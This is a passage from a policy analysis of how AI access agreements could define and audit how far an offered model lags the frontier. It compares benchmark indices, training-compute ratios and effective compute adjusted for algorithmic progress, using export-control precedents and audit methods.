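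In an earlier study, from October 2025, Epoch AI also treated statistical ties as matches. It counted DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 126. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI describes the 2026 gap as slightly larger. But the earlier study averaged over score levels and the later one over days, so some of the difference may come from the method.

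The lag can also vary widely around its average. In the 2025 study, Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, so for a time the lag was zero. If an agreement limits only the average lag to six months, a supplier can let the recipient fall ten months behind and offset this with a shorter lag later. A limit that applies every day prevents this.

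Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

### Lags on public and private tests

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks shows how much the first of these reasons matters. Instead of using an index, the analysts set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. They then measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

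Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the nine public ones. The difference is probably due to contamination, or to heavier tuning of open-weight models for public tests. The analysts suspect that the lag on real work is even longer, because developers also train on the kinds of tasks in private benchmarks.

There are several reasons to treat the figures as rough:

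- Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so the analysts had to judge whether an untested model would have passed a threshold first. They left most of these decisions to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and overruled it only to include more data.
- Developers reported some of the older scores themselves.
- Some of the "private" benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI has seen many of the FrontierMath problems, for instance, which may have made the closed models look better and the lag look longer.
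- To keep private tasks away from the developers, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies. A faulty setup there can lower the scores and lengthen the lag.
- The first model to pass a threshold may have had a lucky run. Closed models usually take more tests, so they have more chances to be lucky.

The threshold method can also give a longer lag than a single match. When a model makes a big advance, it passes several old levels at once, and each one counts toward the average. In Epoch AI's September data, Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to pass the levels of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were 7.9, 7.1 and 5.3 months old. The average lag is 6.8 months, but measured against only the most recent level it passed, Kimi K3 was 5.3 months behind. This may explain part of the difference from Epoch AI's four-month figure, but not the difference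 between public and private tests, since the analysts used the same method for both.

The difference may be smaller in an access agreement if the offered model is an older version of the supplier's own best model, because the same company trained both, probably in similar ways. The difference would grow if the supplier tuned the offered model for the tests in the clause. A limit measured on public tests should therefore be shorter than one measured on private tests.

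### The British estimate for cyber

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

The lower figure is from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. The higher one is from long simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on the narrow tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the 32-step attack on a company network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never led in cyber.

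The range of four to seven months therefore describes only the best open-weight model. A supplier offering DeepSeek V4 Pro could not cite that range for long attacks. AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

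The narrower lag is only limited good news for a recipient. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the open-weight models in this study matched closed models from before those jumps. AISI warns that the result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

Its estimate for AI in general was similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a lag of four to eight months between open and closed models, based on other groups' data. But similar ranges can hide large differences for a single model. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and counted from the earliest closed model with at least the same score. The same rule applied to the September ECI gives GLM-5.2 twice the lag:

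| Test | Closed model used for comparison | GLM-5.2's lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| ECI, September data | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 |

The two indices differ even more for Kimi K3. scaling01 found a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Tests of agents and short programming tasks make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability. A recipient that mainly wants help with office work might reasonably choose this index, but should then ask for a lag much shorter than six months.

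### Wording that fixes the rule

The clause should first define the frontier, counting only models that had the highest score when they were released and using one definition of release for all of them. Even an open-weight model can have two possible release dates. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish the weights only at the end of the month, about two weeks later.

The "first record above" rule is the easiest to check, because anyone with the table of scores can find the date without fitting a line. It also gives the shortest lag of the five rules for Kimi K2.6, which favours the supplier. The recipient can offset this by negotiating for five months instead of six. A fitted line is less sensitive to a single launch, but the agreement would have to specify the line's start date, its shape and the models it is fitted to.

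The parties also need a rule for deciding when two models are tied. Requiring the offered model to be ahead in at least half of the refits, instead of 5 per cent, removes most of the incentive to measure poorly. The clause should also require a minimum number of tests, some of them private.

Finally, the clause has to say when the evaluator measures the lag. A check on the first day of every month catches a model that has grown too old since delivery. Together, these choices could produce the following wording:

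"The lag is the time since a released model first scored higher on the index than the offered model. One model scores higher than another if its score is higher in more than half of the paired refits. On the first day of each month, the lag shall not exceed six months."

Based on the late-May scores, a supplier offering Kimi K2.6 would have complied with this clause on 1 May 2026, because Gemini 3 Pro was still less than six months old. By 1 June, Gemini 3 Pro was more than six months old, so the supplier would have been in breach and would have needed to offer a model at least as good as Gemini 3 Pro.

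## Counting generations of training compute

Every rule for turning a score gap into months depends on test results, which the parties can dispute. They can avoid relying on tests by basing the clause on training compute, for example, "The offered model shall have used at least one tenth of the reference model's training compute." If the reference model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the supplier has to offer a model that took at least 5 × 10²⁵.

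Developers set a compute budget before they start training, so a supplier knows months before a launch which of its older models will satisfy the clause. The parties don't have to agree on prompts, tools or reasoning effort, as they would for a benchmark. Compute also has no maximum, so it cannot saturate as a benchmark does.

However, compute measures what a developer put into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

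### From a ratio to months

A compute ratio implies a lag in time because the largest training runs keep growing:

lag in years = log(multiple) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The multiple is the reference model's compute divided by the offered model's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a tenfold multiple represents a lag of log 10 ÷ log 5, or 1.43 years (about 17 months). Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly growth, so the same multiple could represent a lag of 15 to 20 months.

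| Offered model's minimum share of the reference model's compute | Lag in months at 4× a year | At 5× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| One third | 9.5 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| One fifth | 13.9 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| One tenth | 19.9 | 17.2 | 15.4 |

Parties that want a six-month lag should therefore set the share at about 45 per cent. A full tenfold generation lasts longer than many models stay on sale.

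The growth rate may also change during the agreement. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, whose length Epoch AI found has grown by about 1.4 times a year. On that trend, runs will reach nine months around 2027, and developers have economic reasons not to go beyond that. If runs stopped getting longer and developers did not compensate with more chips, compute would grow by about 3.6 times a year. A tenfold step would then take 22 months, so the recipient would fall more than four months further behind under the same clause.

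The formula describes the industry's largest training runs, and one company's models can depart from it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about three times as much. The formula converts that ratio into a lag of eight and a half months, but GPT-4 came out 29 months before GPT-5.

### Similar scores from very different compute

Moonshot trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The US company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. That is 86 times as much, or almost two tenfold generations. The formula puts Kimi K2.5 33 months behind, yet it came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scores slightly higher on the ECI. Epoch AI's late-May data show how loosely compute and capability are related:

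| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
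| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even a large error would not change the conclusion. If xAI used only a tenth of the estimated compute, Grok 4 would still have taken nearly nine times as much as Kimi K2.5.

Suppose GPT-5 is the reference model and the clause requires at least one tenth of its training compute, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, a model from 2023, easily meets this threshold even though it is 24 points behind GPT-5 on the ECI. A supplier that offered Kimi K2.5 instead would breach the clause, despite that model being less than two points behind GPT-5.

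Better algorithms explain much of the difference between GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5, and effective compute is meant to correct for them. But developers working at the same time also get different amounts of capability from the same compute. xAI and OpenAI released Grok 4 and GPT-5 within a month of each other, and if both estimates are right, GPT-5 scored higher with about an eighth of the compute.

### The US diffusion framework of 2025

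The closest precedent for a lag defined in compute is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, published it in the last days of the Biden administration. Under the framework, eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained largely shut out. Most other countries were in a middle tier, where the Bureau capped the computing power they could import.

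A company in the middle tier that met the Bureau's security conditions could install chips up to a limit that rose each quarter. The Bureau set this limit "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind the cluster it thought the most advanced models would need. The limit tripled from early 2025 to early 2026, so a generation here meant roughly a threefold increase in cluster size.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a tenfold step between generations. It interprets the rule as keeping the middle tier at least a generation behind a frontier of 10²⁶ FLOP, and it places models such as GPT-4 at 10²⁵. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold step takes 17 months, compared with 12 for a fivefold step. An access agreement that promises a model "one generation old" should therefore state how large an increase in compute counts as a generation.

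Middle-tier countries also had a general cap of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, for buyers without the Bureau's special approval. The cap was fixed through 2027. In early 2025 it was larger than the cluster limit that the Bureau had set one generation behind, but by 2027 it would have been less than a sixth of that limit.

A separate part of the framework covered model weights (a model's parameters). Exporters needed a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and the Bureau would normally refuse licences for the middle tier. The Bureau chose compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance, but noted that the relationship holds for a fixed model design and that better measures might appear.

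The Bureau placed no new restrictions on API access, so a customer in India, a middle-tier country, could still have used the newest US model. The framework limited what middle-tier countries could train or host themselves, so it is only a partial precedent for an agreement about which models countries can use.

### How the 10²⁶ line moved

The Bureau saw little point in controlling a closed model that was weaker than one anyone could download, so the 10²⁶ threshold could rise as open-weight models improved. To set the new threshold, officials would identify the best open-weight model using a combination of widely used benchmarks, then estimate how many operations a developer would need to match it with the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt. If the estimate was 3 × 10²⁶, for example, a company would not need a licence to export a closed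 model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. To give exporters certainty, the estimate would not fall when algorithms improved.

This test compares amounts of compute, so an efficient open-weight model might not move the line. Suppose Kimi K2.5 were the best open-weight model and Moonshot had published its methods. Matching it would take at most about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, far below 10²⁶, so the line would not move. Grok 4's weights would still need a licence, even though anyone could download a model with a slightly higher score.

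An access agreement could likewise require the offered model to be at least as good as the best open-weight model. It should compare the two models' scores directly, because converting the open-weight model's capability into compute and back adds error at each step.

The framework was never tested in practice, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office found a year later that the rule had still not been repealed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes a new rule of 19 November 2026 that restored earlier licence requirements for chips. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that Commerce has now formally repealed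 the diffusion framework.

### Fixed limits and a moving frontier

A clause could also set a fixed compute limit, such as by granting access to any model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The lag would then grow as long as frontier compute kept growing. In July 2025 that limit was a fifth of Grok 4's compute, a lag of 12 months under the formula. If frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year, the lag would have reached 24 months by July 2026.

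The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses fixed limits because it would also stop the frontier from advancing. It suggests banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2.5's training compute would be almost six times the higher limit. The draft also restricts research into algorithms so that better methods do not undermine the limits.

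The United States had trouble with fixed limits on computing speed long before modern AI. In the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers according to their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1996 a US company needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in countries such as China or Russia. Ordinary commercial machines kept passing the limit, and the government raised it repeatedly, to 190,000 MTOPS by 2002. It later replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed.

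Those increases happened partly because US manufacturers wanted to sell abroad. Under an access agreement with a fixed limit, the recipient would be the one asking for an increase, and a supplier that wanted a longer lead could refuse. A ratio such as one tenth avoids this problem because the minimum rises with each larger reference model.

### What counts as training compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security counted the operations in a model's large initial training run, called pre-training, and in any later training, but not those used to collect and select data. For a simple model, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP).

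Developers subject to an export control want a low count for every model, so that each one stays under the limit. Under a one-tenth clause, the supplier wants a low count for the reference model and a high one for the offered model. A definition written for export controls can therefore help the supplier evade an access agreement.

**Splitting runs.** Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses another 10²⁶ to turn it into the reference model. If the supplier counts only the second run, the offered model needs 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁵. The count for the reference model should include every earlier run that contributed to its weights.

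In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it to favour the successful ones. Generating the attempts can take a lot of compute, which a supplier could leave out of the count by calling it data collection. If reinforcement learning made up 2 × 10²⁶ of a reference model's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, leaving it out would reduce the minimum for the offered model to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then qualify, although it falls short under the full count.

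**Synthetic data.** Developers also train models on text that other models have written. Under the Bureau's rule, if more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to count the compute that generated the data. If that other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to count the compute used to train it.

This makes sense for export controls, because a small model can learn a lot from a large one. But it creates a loophole in an access agreement. Suppose the supplier trains a small model with 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of it on text written by an unpublished reference model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Under the Bureau's rule, the small model's count would be more than 5.1 × 10²⁶, which is higher than the reference model's count. The clause should therefore count such data for the reference model but not for the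 offered one.

Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If the definition included experiments, the supplier could attribute a large share of them to the offered model. Both counts should exclude experiments and abandoned runs that did not contribute to the final weights.

The supplier can raise the offered model's training compute by training it inefficiently, for example by repeating the same data long after the model has stopped learning from it. This is expensive at the frontier, so a supplier is more likely to offer an inefficient model it already has. It could then report the model's real compute figure without hiding anything.

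A model can also do better by reasoning for longer when it answers a question, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, without using more training compute. The training compute ratio therefore doesn't reflect which reasoning setting the recipient gets, so the agreement still needs the rule that gives the recipient the same settings and usage limits as ordinary customers.

### What an auditor could check

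Outsiders usually cannot calculate the ratio. Epoch AI's data lack compute estimates for most closed models released in 2026, and two of the best-known figures for 2025 are speculative. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a twofold error in an estimate shifts the implied lag by 5.2 months, nearly all of a six-month limit. The clause therefore depends on an auditor with access to the developer's records.

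The auditor could estimate the compute in two ways. The first is to multiply the number of chips by each chip's maximum speed, the share of that speed the run achieved and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, carry out about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The second is to use the model's parameters and training data, as in the six-operations rule. If the model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the auditor should count only the parameters used per token. If the two estimates differ widely, the developer may have left out a run or misreported the data.

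The supplier has a reason to understate the reference model's training compute and overstate the offered model's. For the reference model, the auditor should check chip logs and electricity use for undeclared work. For the offered model, the auditor can count the parameters directly and ask for copies saved at different stages of training. The supplier should also have to keep the records for older models, since it may offer one that is several years old.

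Developers treat parameter counts and training data size as trade secrets, but the recipient doesn't need either figure. The auditor could report only whether the offered model passes the one-tenth limit, and the recipient could have a say in choosing the auditor. The auditor could also compare the final compute count with the budget the developer set before training.

Finding a hidden training run is much harder than checking a declared one. For its proposed ban, MIRI would track chips from the factory, keep large groups of them in monitored facilities and give inspectors continuous physical access. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, together outside such a facility. An access agreement is unlikely to justify inspections on that scale, so the recipient would have to accept some risk that the supplier has not declared every run.

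Even a complete audit could not stop a supplier from offering GPT-4 to meet an obligation measured against GPT-5, because GPT-4 did use almost a third as much training compute.

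## Adjusting compute for algorithmic progress

A limit on raw training compute lets a supplier offer GPT-4 against GPT-5 because it ignores how much training methods improved in the 29 months between them. Effective compute corrects for this:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier is how many times more compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of a chosen baseline date. A clause could read, "The offered model shall have at least one tenth of the reference model's effective compute."

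Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year, and the baseline is GPT-4's release. GPT-4 has a multiplier of 1, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, has a multiplier of 3^(29/12), or about 14. GPT-5 also took about three times as much compute to train, so it has about 45 times GPT-4's effective compute. GPT-4 therefore no longer qualifies. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5, which just missed the limit in raw compute, now qualifies because it is newer than GPT-5 and so has a larger multiplier.

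Both results are sensible, but they depend on the assumed yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Published estimates range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. Two researchers measured a rate of 1.57-fold in 2026. At that rate, GPT-5 has only about nine times GPT-4's effective compute, so the supplier can offer GPT-4 again.

### How researchers estimate the multiplier

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train models with an old method and a new one and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the new method needs half as much, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. Researchers also measure improvements made outside the main training run, such as better prompting, by estimating how much more training compute would have improved the model by the same amount.

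Nobody can rerun a decade of research this way, so the best-known estimate comes from statistics. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They started from a formula that predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

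They then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data, and that both effects grow at a constant rate each year. The rates that best fit the 231 results imply that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain a year. The 95 per cent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

The study extrapolates its estimates to a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, although a steady halving every 8.4 months would give only about 7,400-fold. It found no gain as large as 10,000-fold between actual models in its data, and it warns against relying on the extrapolation. Developers also tended to adopt better methods as they increased their budgets, so the two effects are hard to separate.

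### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss. In the 2025 paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues estimated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same capability score. Their main method gave a sixfold reduction a year. When they instead looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, the central estimate was tenfold, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold.

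MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used scores from Artificial Analysis. For each score level, the study identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. A weighted average of the lines gave a 60-fold gain a year, but the weights were subjective. The median line gave a 16-fold gain.

Experiments on small models give much lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each stage of progress between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model design a 3.7-fold gain. Combining the newest recipe with the newest data gave a gain of 1.57-fold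 a year.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses records from a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The model size and the data barely change, so the records mainly show improvements in method, of about 1.6-fold a year. Some of the winning techniques may not work on larger models.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter by Anson Ho, reviews this literature and gives Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress as tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold. Unlike most of the studies' estimates, this one includes improvements made after the main training run.

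| Source | Evidence | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of 231 models | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Scores on one index | 60× (median line 16×) | subjective weights |
| Gundlach | Contest with small models | 1.6× | none given |
| Patel and Han | Experiments with small models | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
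| Epoch AI | Best guess from the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The narrow range for the experiments covers only measurement noise, not the choice of recipes, data and benchmarks, which Patel and Han say affects their result considerably.

Agreement between sources can also mislead a drafter. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures of roughly threefold to fourfold a year, including a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But one of the three, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the falling price of running models, not the compute needed to train them, so it does not confirm a similar gain in training efficiency.

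### How long a tenfold lag lasts

Effective compute grows faster than training compute, so a tenfold lag in effective compute represents less time than a tenfold lag in training compute. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A tenfold lag in effective compute is then log 10 ÷ log 15, or 0.85 years.

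| Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Length of a tenfold lag in months | Multiple that equals six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 17.2 | 2.2 |
| 2× | 10× | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| 3× | 15× | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| 5× | 25× | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| 10× | 50× | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 50× | 250× | 5.0 | 15.8 |

As the assumed yearly gain from algorithmic progress rises from twofold to fivefold, the lag falls from 12 months to about nine. Across Epoch AI's whole interval for that gain, the lag falls from 12 months to five. Uncertainty about the growth of physical compute matters less. With a threefold yearly algorithmic gain, the lag is 11.1 months if training compute grows fourfold a year and 9.6 months if it grows sixfold.

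These lags hold for models on the frontier trend. Disputes will be about particular pairs of models, and the assumed rate of algorithmic progress can decide the result. If the offered model is one year older than the reference model and used a quarter as much training compute, its effective compute is an eighth of the reference model's if algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, and a twelfth if it triples. Under an agreement that requires at least a tenth, the supplier complies in the first case and breaches in the second.

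The parties could avoid this dispute by writing a fixed rate into the agreement, such as threefold a year. An auditor would then need only each model's training compute and release date. But a fixed rate assumes that all developers have the same methods at the same time, which Epoch AI calls clearly false. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than xAI's Grok 4 with roughly an eighth of the training compute. Because the two models came out a month apart, a threefold annual rate would raise GPT-5's compute by only 10 per cent relative to Grok 4's.

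Calculating a yearly rate of progress from such a pair gives absurd results. Epoch AI assumes a smaller difference between the two models, about fivefold, but even a fivefold improvement in methods each month would compound to 244-million-fold in a year. Most of the difference must therefore come from differences between the companies rather than from progress during that month.

### Gains that grow with scale

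A single multiplier makes sense only if a new method saves the same share of compute on a small model as on a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and found that it fails for the most important improvements.

They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, which small models can achieve, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more training.

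The reason is that loss falls faster with added compute for transformers than for LSTMs. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, the loss of the old method is roughly a × C^(−b), where C is compute, and the loss of the new method is a′ × C^(−b′). If f(C) is the factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed, setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/b′) × C^(1 − b/b′)

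If b equals b′, the exponent of C is zero, so the multiplier is the same at every scale. If b is two thirds of b′, the multiplier grows with the cube root of compute, so it is ten times as large for a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023 at 2023 compute levels, but less than 100-fold for very small models. Two changes account for 88 per cent of the larger figure on a logarithmic scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a better way to divide a growing compute budget between parameters and data. Most of the remaining improvements they tested helped small and large models about equally, and each saved less than half the compute.

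Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and they found little earlier research on how LSTMs scale. Epoch AI calls the argument plausible but points out that it extrapolates from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP across about five orders of magnitude. The exact multipliers are therefore doubtful, but other work supports the direction. A review in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

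Scale dependence favours a supplier that offers a small model trained with its newest methods, because multiplying compute by the quality of the methods can understate that model's lag. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a deliberately extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Suppose A is 100 for both models, and T is 100 for the reference model and 10 for the offered one. Under the ordinary formula, A × T, the offered model is tenfold behind, exactly at the limit. Under the extreme formula it is a hundredfold behind, because the smaller run cannot make full use of the methods. Real models probably fall between these results.

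The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

The choice of baseline could determine whether the supplier complies with an agreement. Suppose both models belong to this series, and the offered one is a year older and took a seventh of the reference model's compute. If the agreement sets a tenfold limit on the gap in effective compute, the offered model meets it when the baseline is ordinary transformers, because the gap is sevenfold, but breaches it when the baseline is LSTMs, because the gap is 7 × 1.63, or 11.4-fold. The clause should therefore name a recent baseline method and the amount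 of compute at which the evaluator compares the methods.

### Different tasks, different multipliers

How efficient a training dataset appears depends on the test. In Patel and Han's experiments, the Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, an older dataset of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The Pile includes computer code, patents and court opinions, which probably help little with the everyday English questions in the ten benchmarks. It might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of programming or legal work.

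A recipient that wants a model for cyber defence needs a multiplier measured on cyber tasks, and one that wants a model for public services needs a different multiplier. If the parties average the multipliers, they must decide how much weight to give each, as they must with the components of a capability index.

Developers also improve models after pre-training, and estimates of compute-equivalent gain suggest that these improvements can matter as much as several years of better pre-training. Epoch AI's review lists a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which found that most individual techniques helped as much as a five- to 30-fold increase in training compute. The review also lists a 2025 estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as from a tenfold increase in training compute. If a supplier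 switched off reasoning in the offered model, the recipient could therefore lose the equivalent of that tenfold increase on such tests, which is the entire agreed lag.

Gains from several techniques do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM and measured a combined gain of 7.9-fold on a small model, whereas multiplying the gains of the individual changes would have predicted 21.7-fold. A supplier that measures each improvement separately and multiplies the results could therefore report almost three times the actual combined gain, even if each figure is genuine.

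Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, complicates the definition. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its larger teacher's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the training compute. A developer cannot use this apparent 33-fold efficiency gain to build a better frontier model, because distillation needs a stronger teacher to exist first. The clause would have to state whether gains from distillation count towards the offered model's effective compute.

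### Company policies that used effective compute

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when a model has changed enough to need new safety tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute in areas relevant to risk. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it doubles in about three months and quadruples in about six.

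Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would have gained from K times as much training compute. The company planned to track effective compute during pre-training using a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. It called the method "an open research question" and reserved the right to replace it.

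The policy required another assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other later improvements had accumulated. It counted these improvements in calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for their effect. Anthropic lacked one even though it knows its own methods and had no counterparty to convince. A supplier and a recipient with opposing interests will find it harder to agree on a multiplier.

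Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy does not attach a multiple to that phrase. It still uses effective compute to illustrate what doubling the pace of AI progress would mean. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and twice the pace would make it 81-fold.

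OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on dangerous capabilities in a few tracked fields, including biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal requirements, says that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

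A rough measure of effective compute does less harm as a trigger for tests than as a lag term. If a company overestimates the increase in effective compute, it runs a test early. If an evaluator overestimates the reference model's effective compute, the supplier may have to provide a newer model than it agreed to.

### How a supplier could shift the result

Outsiders can estimate training compute from chips and electricity, but they cannot infer training methods from these. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that companies may keep some advances secret, and that other advances may work only with one company's combination of models, chips and software. A public, industry-wide estimate of algorithmic progress could therefore be far off for the supplier's two models.

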